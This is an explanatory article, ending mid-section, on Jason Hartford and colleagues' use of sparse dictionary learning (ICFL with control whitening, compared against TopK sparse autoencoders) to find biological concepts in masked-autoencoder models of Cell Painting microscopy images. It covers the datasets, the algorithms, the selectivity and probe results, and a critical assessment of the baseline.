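# Jason Hartford's work on extracting biological concepts from microscopy foundation models with sparse dictionary learning

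## The question, the people and the cell-image models

Sparse dictionary learning describes the internal activity of a neural network as a sum of a few simple patterns drawn from a large learned set. Since 2023 researchers have used it mainly to interpret language models. In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025) tried it on networks trained on microscope images of cells. They asked whether the patterns matched anything a biologist would recognize, such as a cell type, a cell shape or the effect of disabling a gene. The paper's last author is Jason Hartford, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Manchester and at Valence Labs, the research group of the drug-discovery company Recursion.

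In drug discovery, laboratories disable thousands of genes one at a time, photograph the cells, and use a neural network to encode each photograph as a list of numbers, called its representation. Comparing two representations gives a single score for how similar the effects of disabling the two genes are. Donhauser and colleagues wanted a method that would also show which changes the two have in common and where they differ, which the score cannot do.

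An extracted pattern could count as a success if it correlates with a biological label, if the network uses it in its own computations, or if it reveals something biologists did not know. The second claim is stronger than the first, and the third is different from both. Most of the paper's measurements concern correlation, which alone does not establish either of the other two claims.

### Perturbation screens and Cell Painting

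A perturbation is a deliberate change to cells, such as disabling a gene or adding a compound. In the screens discussed here, each well of a plate holds hundreds of cells, and automated equipment applies one perturbation per well. Other wells hold control cells, which go through the same experiment without a perturbation.

The cells then receive a set of fluorescent dyes in a procedure called Cell Painting. According to the review *A Decade in a Systematic Review*, one dye usually binds DNA and so marks the nucleus, while others mark the endoplasmic reticulum (where the cell makes and modifies many of its proteins), the mitochondria, the actin fibers that hold the cell's shape, the nucleoli and RNA, and the Golgi apparatus together with the outer membrane. The standard protocol, described in *Three million images and morphological profiles of cells*, photographs six dyes in five color channels,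 so two dyes share a channel. Recursion's modified version has six channels, so each image is a stack of six grayscale pictures, whereas an ordinary photograph has three. Such screens rest on the assumption, stated in the introduction to *Cell Painting PLUS*, that similar changes in cell shape go with similar modes of action inside the cell.

Biologists disabled genes in two ways to make the images. Small interfering RNA (siRNA) leaves the gene intact and destroys the messenger RNA that carries its instructions. The gene's output falls partly or completely, which is called a "knockdown". The size of the drop is hard to measure. siRNA also often affects other genes, and because it does so consistently, a network can learn those effects as if they came from the target gene. CRISPR cuts the DNA itself, and the resulting mutation represses the gene's function, which is called a "knockout". CRISPR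 misses some cells, so a well of knockout cells usually contains a few that look normal.

The images that Donhauser and colleagues show come from two public collections. RxRx1 uses siRNA, and Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues (2023), in *RxRx1*, count 125,510 images across four cell types, 51 experimental batches and 1,138 perturbations. *MorphGen* (2025) reports that 30 of these perturbations are controls that target no gene. RxRx3 is much larger and uses CRISPR. According to *RxRx3-core* (2025), RxRx3 has 2.2 million wells of HUVECs, which are human blood-vessel cells, with 17,063 gene knockouts and 1,674 compounds at eight concentrations each.

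Sypetkowski and colleagues built RxRx1 to study batch effects, which are differences between experiments caused by laboratory conditions rather than the perturbation. These differences are visible to the naked eye in the RxRx1 images. A network that encodes images faithfully will also encode batch effects, and a method that extracts patterns from the network may extract batch effects along with the biology.

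### Why one score is not enough

Celik, Hütter and colleagues (2024), in *Building, benchmarking, and exploring perturbative maps of transcriptional and morphological data*, set out how a screen becomes a "map of biology". A researcher encodes each well as a representation, discards bad wells, corrects for batch effects using the controls, and averages the wells that received the same perturbation. Each gene now has one vector. For every pair of genes the researcher then computes the cosine similarity,

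cos(x_A, x_B) = (x_A · x_B) / (‖x_A‖ ‖x_B‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways.

These maps work well enough to be useful. The standard test takes the most extreme 10% of all pairwise scores and measures what share of known gene relationships fall among them, so a random map would recover 10%. The best network in *Masked Autoencoders for Microscopy are Scalable Learners of Cellular Biology* (Kraus, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, 2024) recovered about 62% of the relationships in CORUM, a database of protein complexes, but only 27% of those in Reactome, a database of pathways. Celik and colleagues used their maps to propose a role for C18orf21, a previously uncharacterized gene, in a complex that processes RNA.

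A map of this kind suggests that two genes belong together but doesn't show why. Suppose three invented knockouts can change only a cell's length, the crowding around it, and the size of its mitochondria. Knockout A changes length and crowding, which gives the vector (1, 1, 0). Knockout B changes length and mitochondria, (1, 0, 1), and knockout C changes crowding and mitochondria, (0, 1, 1). Every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, but for a different reason: A and B share a change in length, A and C a change in crowding, and B and C a change in mitochondria. The reason can be read from these vectors because we know what each entry stands for, but a real representation has more than a thousand entries, none of them labeled.

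### The two masked autoencoders

The representations come from masked autoencoders (MAEs), networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of images. Many earlier microscopy networks were trained on labeled images to classify which perturbation the cells had received. Kraus and colleagues found that this approach got worse when they scaled it up naively. Their MAEs need no labels. In the variant relevant here, each 256-by-256-pixel training crop is divided into 1,024 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and 75% of them are hidden. An encoder turns the visible patches into vectors, and a much smaller decoder predicts the pixels of the hidden ones. Training mainly minimizes the squared error on the hidden patches.

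Kraus and colleagues tested whether learning to guess pixels teaches a network biology by evaluating one network at several points in its training. As its reconstructions improved, its recall of relationships in StringDB, another protein database, rose from 40.5% after one pass through the data to 47.4% after 46 passes. They also showed that a linear formula could predict many standard measurements of cell shape, texture and brightness from the representations of their best MAE. The representations therefore already contain information about the form of the cells, which is lost only when the researcher reduces two of them to a single cosine.

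Donhauser and colleagues studied two such networks. MAE-L follows the design of Kraus and colleagues, and MAE-G follows the larger design in *ViTally Consistent* (Kenyon-Dean, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper co-authored by Donhauser and Hartford. The larger network in that paper was trained on more than 8 billion crops from a curated set of 16 million images.

| | MAE-L | MAE-G |
|---|---|---|
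| Parameters | 330 million | 1.9 billion |
| Layers in the encoder | 24 | 48 |
| Numbers in each representation | 1,024 | 1,664 |
| Layer that supplies the representations | 16 | 33 |

The encoder produces one vector per patch at every layer. Donhauser and colleagues averaged the patch vectors at the chosen layer to get a single vector for each crop. Averaging discards the position of each patch, and a crop usually contains several cells, so the vector describes a small population of cells.

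Both chosen layers lie about two thirds of the way through the encoder. The last layers of an MAE prepare for predicting pixels, so the authors expected middle layers to hold more of the abstract information that the network uses. To pick the exact layer, they trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers that test what information a representation holds, to sort CRISPR knockouts into 39 groups of genes with related functions. They kept the layer where the probes did best. The best layer depends on the task. In *ViTally Consistent*, a probe on siRNA perturbations did best at layer 38 of the larger network. Using gene groups to choose the layer also meant that knowledge of gene function had shaped the set-up before any dictionary learning began.

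### Superposition and the dictionary model

It is usually hard to work out what each of the 1,664 numbers in a representation stands for. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because a network encodes many more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a direction in the space of representations and letting the directions overlap. A space of 1,664 dimensions has room for only 1,664 perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts are present at once, but they make any single number hard to interpret because it takes part in many concepts.

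Donhauser and colleagues take their version of the hypothesis from work on language models by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic in 2023, and write it as

x ≈ Wz = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z_M W_M, with ‖z‖₀ ≪ d.

Here x is a representation with d numbers. W is the dictionary, a matrix whose M columns are the feature directions. The feature z_m is the weight on direction W_m for this image, and it is active when nonzero. The number of active features is ‖z‖₀, which the condition on the right requires to be far smaller than d. In the main experiments, M is 8,192 and at most 100 features are active for any one image. For MAE-G, M is about five times d.

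The sparsity condition matters because there are more directions than dimensions, so infinitely many choices of z can reproduce the same x. Most of them would spread the image over thousands of directions and explain nothing. Requiring z to have few nonzero entries narrows the choice. Neither W nor z is known at the start, so an algorithm has to learn the directions from many images. The paper introduces a new algorithm for this, Iterative Codebook Feature Learning, and combines it with a rescaling step based on control cells.

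If the model holds, a biologist can compare two knockouts feature by feature instead of relying on a single score. The difference between their representations is approximately the sum of (z_A,m − z_B,m)W_m over all directions. When each representation has at most 100 active features, at most 200 terms can be nonzero, and the biologist can study each one by looking at the images in which that feature is strongest. This assumes that the network stores biological properties as directions that add together. The dictionary would miss a property stored in a more complicated form, or split it across several features.

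### Why success with text might not carry over

The evidence for the dictionary model came largely from networks trained with text. Language models learn to predict the next word, and the best-known image models in this line of work, such as CLIP, learned to match pictures with captions. Text is already divided into human concepts, so tracking the distinctions that people name helps a network predict it. A masked autoencoder for microscopy learns to predict pixels instead, and focus, lighting or cell density could help with that as easily as the state of a pathway.

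The earlier successes also came from prose, board games and everyday photographs, which people understand without training. Donhauser and colleagues raise the concern that the method may find meaningful features only where researchers already know what to look for. Cell images are a hard test of this because even experts struggle to see many of the differences that a network detects, so a feature might track something real that a person looking at it can't interpret.

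Hartford and his coauthors call the networks they study completely unsupervised, which is accurate for the training of the MAEs. The wider procedure also uses biological knowledge, because gene groups guided the choice of layer and control cells guide the rescaling, a step they describe as weak supervision. The experiments therefore test whether a network that never saw text contains features people can recognize, given some help in finding them.

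### Hartford's part and his earlier work

The paper has seven authors. Konstantin Donhauser, of ETH Zürich, and Kristina Ulicna, of Valence Labs and Recursion, are equal first authors. Donhauser did the work as an intern at Valence Labs. Hartford is last author, and he and Ulicna are the corresponding authors. The paper uses "we" throughout and doesn't attribute any idea to one person, so its views are joint, not Hartford's alone.

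This work fits Hartford's research program. On his website, he describes his work as building "tools to enable scientific discovery from complex, high-dimensional data" and lists causal representation learning among his main subjects. Researchers in that field try to recover the hidden variables that produced raw data such as pixels.

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, studied a problem that resembles a gene screen. In their running example, the hidden variables z are the coordinates of several balls, and an unknown function g turns them into an image x = g(z). An agent nudges the balls, which adds an unknown vector δ to z and produces a second image x̃. The learner is given only the two images. It trains an encoder f, together with a guess δ′ for each nudge, so that f(x̃) = f(x) + δ′. An encoder that mapped every image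 to zero would satisfy this trivially, so the guesses must span all the dimensions of z.

They proved that if the real nudges are varied enough to span those dimensions too, the encoder recovers the hidden variables up to an invertible linear mixture and a constant shift. Each recovered number could still blend the positions of several balls. Sparsity removes this mixing when every nudge changes just one coordinate and the learner's guesses are restricted in the same way. The encoder then recovers each coordinate separately, up to its order, scale and starting point.

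The proof does not apply to the screens, even though a gene knockout also perturbs a hidden state. In the main version of the theorem, the learner is given observations of the same scene before and after each perturbation. In a screen, the control and knockout cells are different cells in different wells, and disabling one gene can change many things at once. The sparsity assumptions also differ. Ahuja and colleagues assume that each perturbation changes few variables, whereas Donhauser and colleagues assume that each image contains few concepts. Donhauser and colleagues do not prove that their features match the true causes of what the images show.

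Donhauser and colleagues distinguish their approach from causal representation learning in two ways. Causal representation learning looks for a small set of factors that together account for the variation in the data, while a dictionary holds thousands of concepts, most of them absent from any given image. Causal representation learning also aims to build a network whose outputs are interpretable from the start, whereas Donhauser and colleagues look for interpretable directions in a finished network without changing its weights. They could therefore use large existing models, but the training of those models had not favored directions that a biologist could interpret.

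## How the method finds sparse features

The method starts with the single vector that the MAE produces for each crop. Donhauser and colleagues subtract the average vector of the control cells, rescale the result so that control cells vary equally in every direction, and then scale it to length 1. A search then picks at most 100 feature directions whose weighted sum approximates the vector, and a gradient step adjusts those directions to improve the approximation. Training repeats both steps over 300,000 batches of crops.

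### Preparing the representations

Subtracting the control average puts the unperturbed state at the origin, so each vector describes how a crop differs from unperturbed cells. Without the rescaling, dictionary learning would focus mainly on the directions with the most variance, because it minimizes the squared distance between a vector and its reconstruction. In cell images, much of that variance comes from processes such as the cell cycle, which occur in every well whatever the perturbation.

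Control whitening shrinks this shared variation. It applies the map

T(x) = P(x − μ),

where μ is the average of the control cells and P is a matrix from principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary. P divides each of these directions by the standard deviation of the controls along it. The controls then have variance 1 in every direction.

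Suppose the control cells vary with a standard deviation of 10 along a cell-cycle direction and 0.5 along another direction. A knockout shifts the cells by 1 along each, so the shift is (1, 1). Whitening turns it into (1/10, 1/0.5) = (0.1, 2), which reduces the cell-cycle part from half of the shift's squared length to about 0.25%. Including a direction for the other change in the dictionary now reduces the reconstruction error much more, because that change is large compared with the normal variation among control cells.

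This step is weakly supervised because the algorithm uses labels for which wells are controls, but not for which gene a well is missing. It assumes that variation among controls is uninteresting. If a knockout acts mainly by changing how cells move through the cell cycle, whitening therefore shrinks its real effect along with the ordinary variation.

Whitening can also enlarge noise. If the controls vary by only 0.01 along some direction, an accidental shift of 0.02 becomes 2, as large as the real effect in the example. Whitened controls also have variance 1 in each of the 1,664 directions of MAE-G, and a sum of a few directions cannot capture such evenly spread variation well. Donhauser and colleagues therefore expected whitening to make the reconstructions worse. Their controls were all HUVECs, so the procedure does not specifically shrink differences between cell types.

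Scaling to length 1 then discards a crop's distance from the average control and keeps only the direction of the difference, so mild and severe versions of the same change end up at the same point. The dictionary therefore describes whitened, rescaled vectors. To interpret a feature direction in the network's own coordinates, one has to map it back through the inverse of P.

### The baseline: a TopK sparse autoencoder

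The TopK SAE is a design from 2013 that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues adapted to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). It computes the features and the reconstruction as

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = Wz + b.

The encoder W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature. Multiplying it by x − b, where b is a learned offset, gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the dictionary W turns the result back into a vector. (Donhauser and colleagues print the offset outside the inner bracket, probably by mistake, since its dimensions do not fit there.) Training adjusts W_enc, W and b together to minimize ‖x − x̂‖².

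The encoder selects all features in one pass. Keeping or dropping one feature doesn't change the score of any other, even if their directions overlap and describe much the same part of x.

### Iterative Codebook Feature Learning

ICFL drops the learned encoder and searches the dictionary afresh for every vector. Given the current directions W and offset b, the search goes as follows:

1. Start with the remainder r = x − b.
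2. Take the inner product of r with every feature direction and choose the L directions with the largest values.
3. Find, by least squares, the weights on these L directions that come closest to r.
4. Subtract the weighted sum from r, which leaves a new remainder.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until J rounds are complete, and add up the weights from all rounds to get z.

At most J × L features are active, and there can be fewer because the search may choose the same direction in more than one round. Least squares can also give a direction a negative weight, whereas the scores a TopK SAE keeps are almost always positive.

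After finding z, the algorithm updates the dictionary by gradient descent on ‖x − Wz − b‖². It holds z fixed, so it doesn't have to compute how changing the dictionary would change the search result. Each update moves the active directions toward the part of x that the reconstruction missed, in proportion to their weights, and leaves inactive directions unchanged.

To stay within the limit of 100 active features, ICFL runs J = 20 rounds with L = 5, and the TopK SAE has K = 100. Donhauser and colleagues trained both on 40 million crops in batches of 8,192, using each crop about 61 times.

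The search is a variant of orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard signal-processing algorithm. Orthogonal matching pursuit uses a given dictionary and adds one direction at a time, which would take 100 steps per vector here. After each addition, it refits the weights of all the directions chosen so far, whereas ICFL fits only the weights of the current round's L directions and leaves earlier weights unchanged.

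This saves computation but can distort the weights. For example, if two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), and x is 0.6 of the first plus 0.5 of the second, then x is (1, 0.3, 0). A search that chooses one direction per round picks the first with weight 1, because it also absorbs most of the second. The second then gets a weight of only 0.18. Orthogonal matching pursuit would correct the weights to 0.6 and 0.5. ICFL gets them right only if it picks both directions in the same round. When directions overlap, a feature's weight is therefore an imperfect measure of how much of a concept is present.

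ICFL also has to keep its directions from becoming near-copies of each other. Every 100 training steps, it looks for pairs of directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9 and replaces one of each pair with a random direction. Donhauser and colleagues describe this as a low-compute substitute for strictly limiting similarity. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so if the network stores two distinct concepts closer together than that, the dictionary can't keep a separate direction for each.

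Hartford and his coauthors' method, ICFL, does dictionary learning without a learned encoder, so the term "sparse autoencoder" describes it only loosely, though it fits the TopK baseline well.

### Why it helps to choose in rounds

A dictionary might contain the three directions (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The vector x = (3, 0, 1) is exactly 3 times the first direction plus 1 times the third. Its inner products with the three directions are 3, 2.4 and 1.

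A search that takes the two best matches at once picks the first and second directions, though the second scores well only because it resembles the first. Both have zero in the last coordinate, so the best reconstruction from them is (3, 0, 0), which leaves out the third direction.

If the search takes one direction at a time, it picks the first with weight 3 and subtracts it, which leaves (0, 0, 1). The inner products with this remainder are 0, 0 and 1, so the search next picks the third direction with weight 1 and recovers x exactly. Subtracting the dominant direction removes its look-alike's advantage. ICFL picks five directions per round, so look-alikes can still take some of the places in a round, but it can pick weaker directions in later rounds.

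A TopK SAE can avoid this mistake because it learns its encoder separately from its dictionary. An encoder with the rows (1, −1.33, 0), (0, 1.67, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would give x the scores 3, 0 and 1, so keeping the top two would select the correct directions. The negative entry corrects for the overlap between the first and second directions. Gao and colleagues start training with an encoder that copies the dictionary, which makes the mistake, but training can correct it. No linear encoder can undo every overlap among 8,192 directions in 1,664 dimensions, however, so a TopK SAE's performance depends on which directions tend to occur together and on how well training goes.

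### Dead features

The TopK SAE trained poorly in Donhauser and colleagues' experiments. They counted a feature as dead if it was active for fewer than one in 100,000 inputs over the last 1,000 training steps, or fewer than about 82 of 8.2 million crops.

| | ICFL | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Dead features without whitening | 55 | 7,640 |
| Dead features with whitening | 341 | 8,026 |
| Live features without whitening | 8,137 | 552 |
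| Live features with whitening | 7,851 | 166 |

The whitened TopK SAE had only 166 live features, and 100 had to be active for each crop, so the average live feature was active for about 60% of all crops. A feature that common can hardly mark a particular gene or cell type. With whitened ICFL, the average live feature is active for at most about 1.3% of crops. Having so few live features also limits what the TopK SAE can reconstruct, because 166 directions span at most 166 dimensions, a tenth of MAE-G's space, while whitening spreads the variation of the controls over the whole space.

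Part of ICFL's advantage comes from having no encoder rows. In a TopK SAE, a feature that never reaches the top K gets no gradient, so its encoder row is never corrected. In ICFL, a direction gets an update as long as it matches what remains of some crop after the dominant directions are removed.

ICFL also reconstructed the representations better. Donhauser and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each vector and its reconstruction on held-out crops. With whitening, ICFL scored much higher than the TopK SAE at every sparsity level they tried. Its features were also more selective, although linear probes did about equally well on the two methods' reconstructions. When they varied the learning rate, the TopK SAE became unstable under whitening but ICFL did not.

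### Whether the baseline was well tuned

A dictionary in which 98% of the features are dead is a weak baseline. Gao and colleagues had already seen this problem in language models, where up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They reduced it by starting the encoder as a copy of the dictionary and adding an auxiliary loss. This loss gives the dead features a gradient by training them to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With both changes, only 7% of the features were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million.

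Donhauser and colleagues describe the auxiliary loss in the same sentence where they introduce dead features and point to their own counts. But the training loss they give for the TopK SAE contains only the reconstruction error, and they don't say in either the ICML paper or the February 2025 preprint that the baseline used the auxiliary loss or the special starting point. Without whitening, 93% of features died, which is close to what Gao and colleagues saw with no countermeasures. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the baseline had no countermeasures either.

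The high number of dead features could also have occurred with the auxiliary loss in place. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on language, vision, protein and genomic models. They could find settings that left no dead features for every language model, but in many protein and vision models most features died whatever they tried. In the worst cases, at least 75% of features stayed dead even with the auxiliary loss.

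They traced most of these deaths to the average of the training data. If w is a feature's encoder row and m is the average representation, the feature's score splits into two parts,

w · x = w · m + w · (x − m).

The first part is the same for every input. When m is large compared with the variation around it, this constant part determines which features are selected, so the same features are selected for every input. The ratio of the two sizes predicted which models would start training with many dead features, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 454 combinations of model and layer. In the extreme case, only K features are ever selected. For a dictionary of 8,192 features with K = 100, that would leave 8,092 dead. The whitened baseline of Donhauser and colleagues came close to this limit, with 8,026 dead features.

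Simon and colleagues reduced the number of dead features by first subtracting the average of the training data. On the protein model AlphaFold3, this cut the share of features that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. In a few layers, some features still died because most of the variance lay in a small number of directions, and PCA whitening fixed this.

In the cell-image experiments, by contrast, whitening made the TopK SAE worse. The most likely reason is that the two groups whitened with different data. Simon and colleagues equalized the variance of the same data they trained the SAE on. Donhauser and colleagues equalized the variance of control cells, then trained on perturbed cells. The average of the perturbed cells can be far from that of the controls, and perturbed cells can vary much more in some directions than in others. Either problem would produce dead features,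 and whitening with control cells could make both problems worse. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, subtracting the average of the training crops after whitening might have recovered much of the TopK SAE's lost performance.

Donhauser and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ throughout because reconstruction stopped improving beyond that value. They note that the whitened TopK SAE was an exception, so it may have needed a different rate. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) tuned the learning rate for TopK SAEs on gene-expression models, used the auxiliary loss, and kept between 68% and more than 99% of the features active.

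ICFL worked on these representations with little special care, which is useful in practice. The comparison doesn't establish how much of the gap a carefully tuned TopK SAE would close.

### Evidence from a similar algorithm

The matching-pursuit autoencoder (MP-SAE), which Costa, Fel and colleagues built in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), provides better evidence that searching in rounds improves reconstruction. Like ICFL, it has no separate encoder weights and picks directions by how well they match what remains of the vector. But it picks only one direction per step and uses the inner product of that direction with the remainder as the weight, so there is no least-squares fit.

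Costa and colleagues tested the MP-SAE on four networks trained on everyday images: SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a standard vision transformer. On all four, it explained more of the variance than the other sparse autoencoders with a similar number of active features. Each further step can only reduce the error or leave it unchanged, so a user can ask for more features after training, whereas a TopK SAE trained for one value of K may get worse when the user changes K. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, which the group describes in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the MP-SAE kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the one-pass autoencoders leveled off.

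The group also found that the MP-SAE learned dictionaries whose directions overlap more than those of other autoencoders, although the directions it selects for any single input overlap less. The dictionary can contain similar directions because subtracting one from the input also removes most of what the other would capture, so the search is less likely to select both. ICFL should share this property, except where its random resets limit it.

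Costa and colleagues built the MP-SAE to find concepts arranged in a hierarchy, such as a general category and its subtypes. They say they did not intend it as a superior architecture, and warn that it may suit flat or entangled concepts poorly. Its greedy search takes the best immediate step and never reconsiders, so it can miss the best overall combination. They also warn that extreme noise may disrupt the search, which matters for ICFL because control whitening can amplify noise.

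Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee better features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial representations from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions to test whether autoencoders could recover them. Matching-pursuit autoencoders reconstructed the data well without learning the true directions. Matching pursuit chooses each direction to fit what the previous choices left unexplained. When thousands of directions overlap, it can nearly always find one that reduces the error, whether or not the corresponding concept is present. Matryoshka autoencoders, which have a nested design, recovered the true directions best but reconstructed the data poorly.

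Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test ICFL, and its least-squares fits and random resets might change the outcome. But ICFL is just as free to fit each remainder, and whitened cell images contain plenty of noise for it to fit. Its high reconstruction scores are therefore weak evidence that its directions correspond to concepts in the network.

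## How strongly the features track biological labels

Comparing the features with existing biological labels is a more direct test than reconstruction. A feature that corresponds to a cell type or to the effect of disabling a gene should be active more often in images with that label than in other images. Donhauser and colleagues measured this for each feature, and they used linear probes to measure how much information about the labels the features contain collectively.

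### Selectivity

For every image, they computed the features of the central crop. Each feature then received two scores for each label. If p_i is the share of images with label i in which the feature is active, the scores are

average selectivity = p_i − (the share among images with other labels),

maximum selectivity = p_i − (the highest share for any single other label).

Suppose a feature is active in 60% of the images for gene A and 5% on average for the other genes, including 40% for gene B. Its average selectivity for gene A is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, which makes it look like a marker of that gene. Its maximum selectivity is only 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, because it is also often active for gene B. If A and B belong to the same pathway, a feature that tracks their shared effect should have this pattern, so a low maximum selectivity is not necessarily a flaw.

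Neither score uses the size or sign of a feature's weight. ICFL allows negative weights, so a feature could count as active both when cells are unusually long and when they are unusually round.

### Five sets of labels

The labels cover 23 cell types, 272 experimental batches, the 1,138 siRNA perturbations of RxRx1, five single CRISPR knockouts and 39 groups of CRISPR knockouts. The five single knockouts have strong effects that look similar across cell types. Each group contains genes that work together, for example in a protein complex or a signaling pathway. All the images except the cell-type images show HUVECs.

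Each probe is a logistic regression that predicts the label from a well's average representation over 36 crops. Donhauser and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the accuracy for each label averaged over all labels, so a few common labels can't dominate the result. Random guessing scores one divided by the number of labels. Training and test images come from different experiments, which stops a probe from succeeding by learning which genes went with which laboratory conditions. The batch task is the exception because its probe has to predict the experiment itself.

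The table gives probe accuracy on the original MAE-G representations and the number of ICFL features, out of 8,192, whose average selectivity exceeds a threshold for at least one label. The February 2025 preprint by Donhauser and colleagues includes the 0.1 threshold, but the ICML version does not.

| Labels | Samples | Chance | Probe accuracy | Features above 0.5 | Features above 0.2 | Features above 0.1 |
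|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 cell types | 110,971 | 4.3% | 97.2% | 73 | 455 | 928 |
| 272 batches | 80,000 | 0.4% | 87.8% | 11 | 77 | 243 |
| 1,138 siRNA perturbations | 81,224 | 0.09% | 51.6% | 0 | 141 | 681 |
| 5 CRISPR knockouts | 79,555 | 20% | 94.6% | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| 39 gene groups | 57,863 | 2.6% | 32.1% | 0 | 37 | 166 |

The probes do far better than chance on every task, including the siRNA task, where they identify the right perturbation out of 1,138 about half the time. Single features are much weaker. No feature reaches 0.5 for any of the three genetic tasks, and only 37 (about 0.5% of the dictionary) exceed 0.2 for a gene group.

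The contrast is clearest for the five knockouts, which a probe identifies 94.6% of the time although only two features have a selectivity above 0.2. A probe can combine all 1,664 numbers of a representation averaged over 36 crops, whereas selectivity depends only on whether a single feature is active in a single crop. A feature also has fewer chances to be selective for something in a task with five labels than in one with 1,138, so the counts in different rows are not directly comparable.

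Some features track batches, with 77 above 0.2, about twice as many as for gene groups, and 11 above 0.5. A biologist who recognizes such a feature can ignore it, which is harder to do with a single similarity score.

Batch features can be mistaken for gene features when a laboratory tested a gene in only a few experiments, because a feature that marks those experiments will also appear selective for the gene. The split by experiment protects the probes against this error, but Donhauser and colleagues computed selectivity on every image and describe no such split for it.

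### What survives reconstruction

To measure how much label information the dictionary loses, they trained the same probes on the reconstructions Wz. The probes kept almost all of their accuracy for cell types, batches and the five strong knockouts. For the siRNA perturbations and gene groups, they write in the results section that a "substantial amount" of the signal is preserved, but in the conclusion they report a significant drop on tasks with subtler changes. Both can be true, but the loss is on the tasks that matter most for finding new biology.

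The paper gives three possible reasons why the features miss some information about subtle changes. The dictionary-learning method may be inadequate, the networks may be too small, or the networks may not store these changes as linear directions. A better dictionary-learning algorithm could fix only the first problem. Linear probes find some of this information in the original representations, which partly rules out the third explanation, but the information could still be spread over too many directions for 100 features to capture.

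### What whitening and ICFL each contribute

Control whitening and ICFL improve different measurements. With whitening, probes were about equally accurate on reconstructions from ICFL and the TopK SAE, and their accuracy clearly fell when whitening was removed. Allowing more active features also raised accuracy on the gene groups, but by less than whitening did. Most of the gain in probe accuracy therefore comes from whitening, which works with either algorithm.

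ICFL's features consistently scored higher on selectivity than those of the TopK SAE. Almost every cell type had an ICFL feature with high selectivity, while the best scores for more complex labels were around 0.1 or higher. But when both methods use whitening, the probe results don't support Donhauser and colleagues' claim that ICFL with whitening "retained more biological signal than TopK SAEs".

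The tie on the probes also limits what we can conclude from their accuracy. If a probe does as well on reconstructions from the whitened TopK SAE's 166 live features as on those from ICFL's thousands, then a small set of common patterns can be enough for good accuracy, without a dictionary that separates biology into many distinct concepts.

Selectivity is closer to what a biologist needs from a feature, but the gap in selectivity depends partly on the weak baseline. The average live feature of the whitened TopK SAE was active in 60% of all crops, and a feature active that often can't exceed an average selectivity of about 0.4 for a rare label.

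### The effect of a larger network

Donhauser and colleagues repeated the measurements with a smaller network, MAE-L. The two networks did about equally well on simple tasks such as cell type, but the larger MAE-G did consistently better on the siRNA perturbations and gene groups. This held for the original representations and for the reconstructions from both algorithms. ICFL's features were also more selective with MAE-G, while the TopK SAE's features were much less selective, even though its probe accuracy did not fall.

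Hartford and his coauthors conclude that dictionary learning benefits from larger models. The original representations also improved with the larger model, so much of the benefit may come from the network rather than the dictionary. The comparison also covers only two networks, and a dictionary of 8,192 directions is eight times the dimension of MAE-L but only five times that of MAE-G.

Where in the network they took the representations from mattered less. Their main results use the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Using only the output of the attention block, the part of a layer that moves information between patches, changed probe accuracy on the original representations by at most two percentage points on any task.

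### Comparison with hand-made measurements

CellProfiler, a widely used program that long predates masked autoencoders, finds each cell in an image and measures properties such as its size, shape and texture. Donhauser and colleagues compared ICFL with 964 CellProfiler features on a subset of the RxRx1 perturbations, averaging each measurement over the cells in an image.

A CellProfiler measurement such as cell area is never zero, so Hartford and his coauthors counted it as active when it was unusually low or unusually high. They set the cutoffs so that about 100 of the 964 measurements were active in an average image, the same number as for ICFL. For each perturbation, they then took the highest average selectivity that any feature reached, and on this score ICFL almost matched CellProfiler.

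This is a good result for features that nobody designed, but the two feature sets still differ when the number of active features is matched. With 100 of 964 active, a typical CellProfiler feature is active in about 10% of images, compared with about 1% for a typical ICFL feature. ICFL also has more than eight times as many features to choose the highest score from. The cutoffs discard most of the information in CellProfiler's continuous measurements, and CellProfiler did best with about 300 active features, so its lead is larger at that setting.

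The best ICFL and CellProfiler scores had a correlation of 0.71 across perturbations. Donhauser and colleagues take this to suggest that ICFL finds patterns similar to those CellProfiler measures. But the correlation compares how well each perturbation can be detected, not what the features measure. A knockout that kills most of the cells would score high with almost any set of features, and one with no visible effect would score low. Correlating individual ICFL features with individual CellProfiler measurements across images would test the similarity directly.

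The paper also describes the ICFL and CellProfiler features as comparably interpretable, but selectivity doesn't measure interpretability. A CellProfiler feature comes with a definition, while someone still has to work out what an ICFL feature with the same selectivity score means.

### Whether the network uses linear concepts

All of these results concern correlation. In an appendix, Donhauser and colleagues ask whether linear directions mean anything to the network itself, or whether they are only rough traces of something more complicated. Their argument uses the connection between the two halves of MAE-G. The encoder produces 1,664 numbers per patch, but the decoder accepts only 512, so a matrix D compresses one into the other. Any encoder vector splits into two parts,

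x = x_row + x_null, with Dx = Dx_row.

The first part lies in the 512 dimensions that D passes to the decoder, and the second lies in the remaining 1,152, which D maps to zero.

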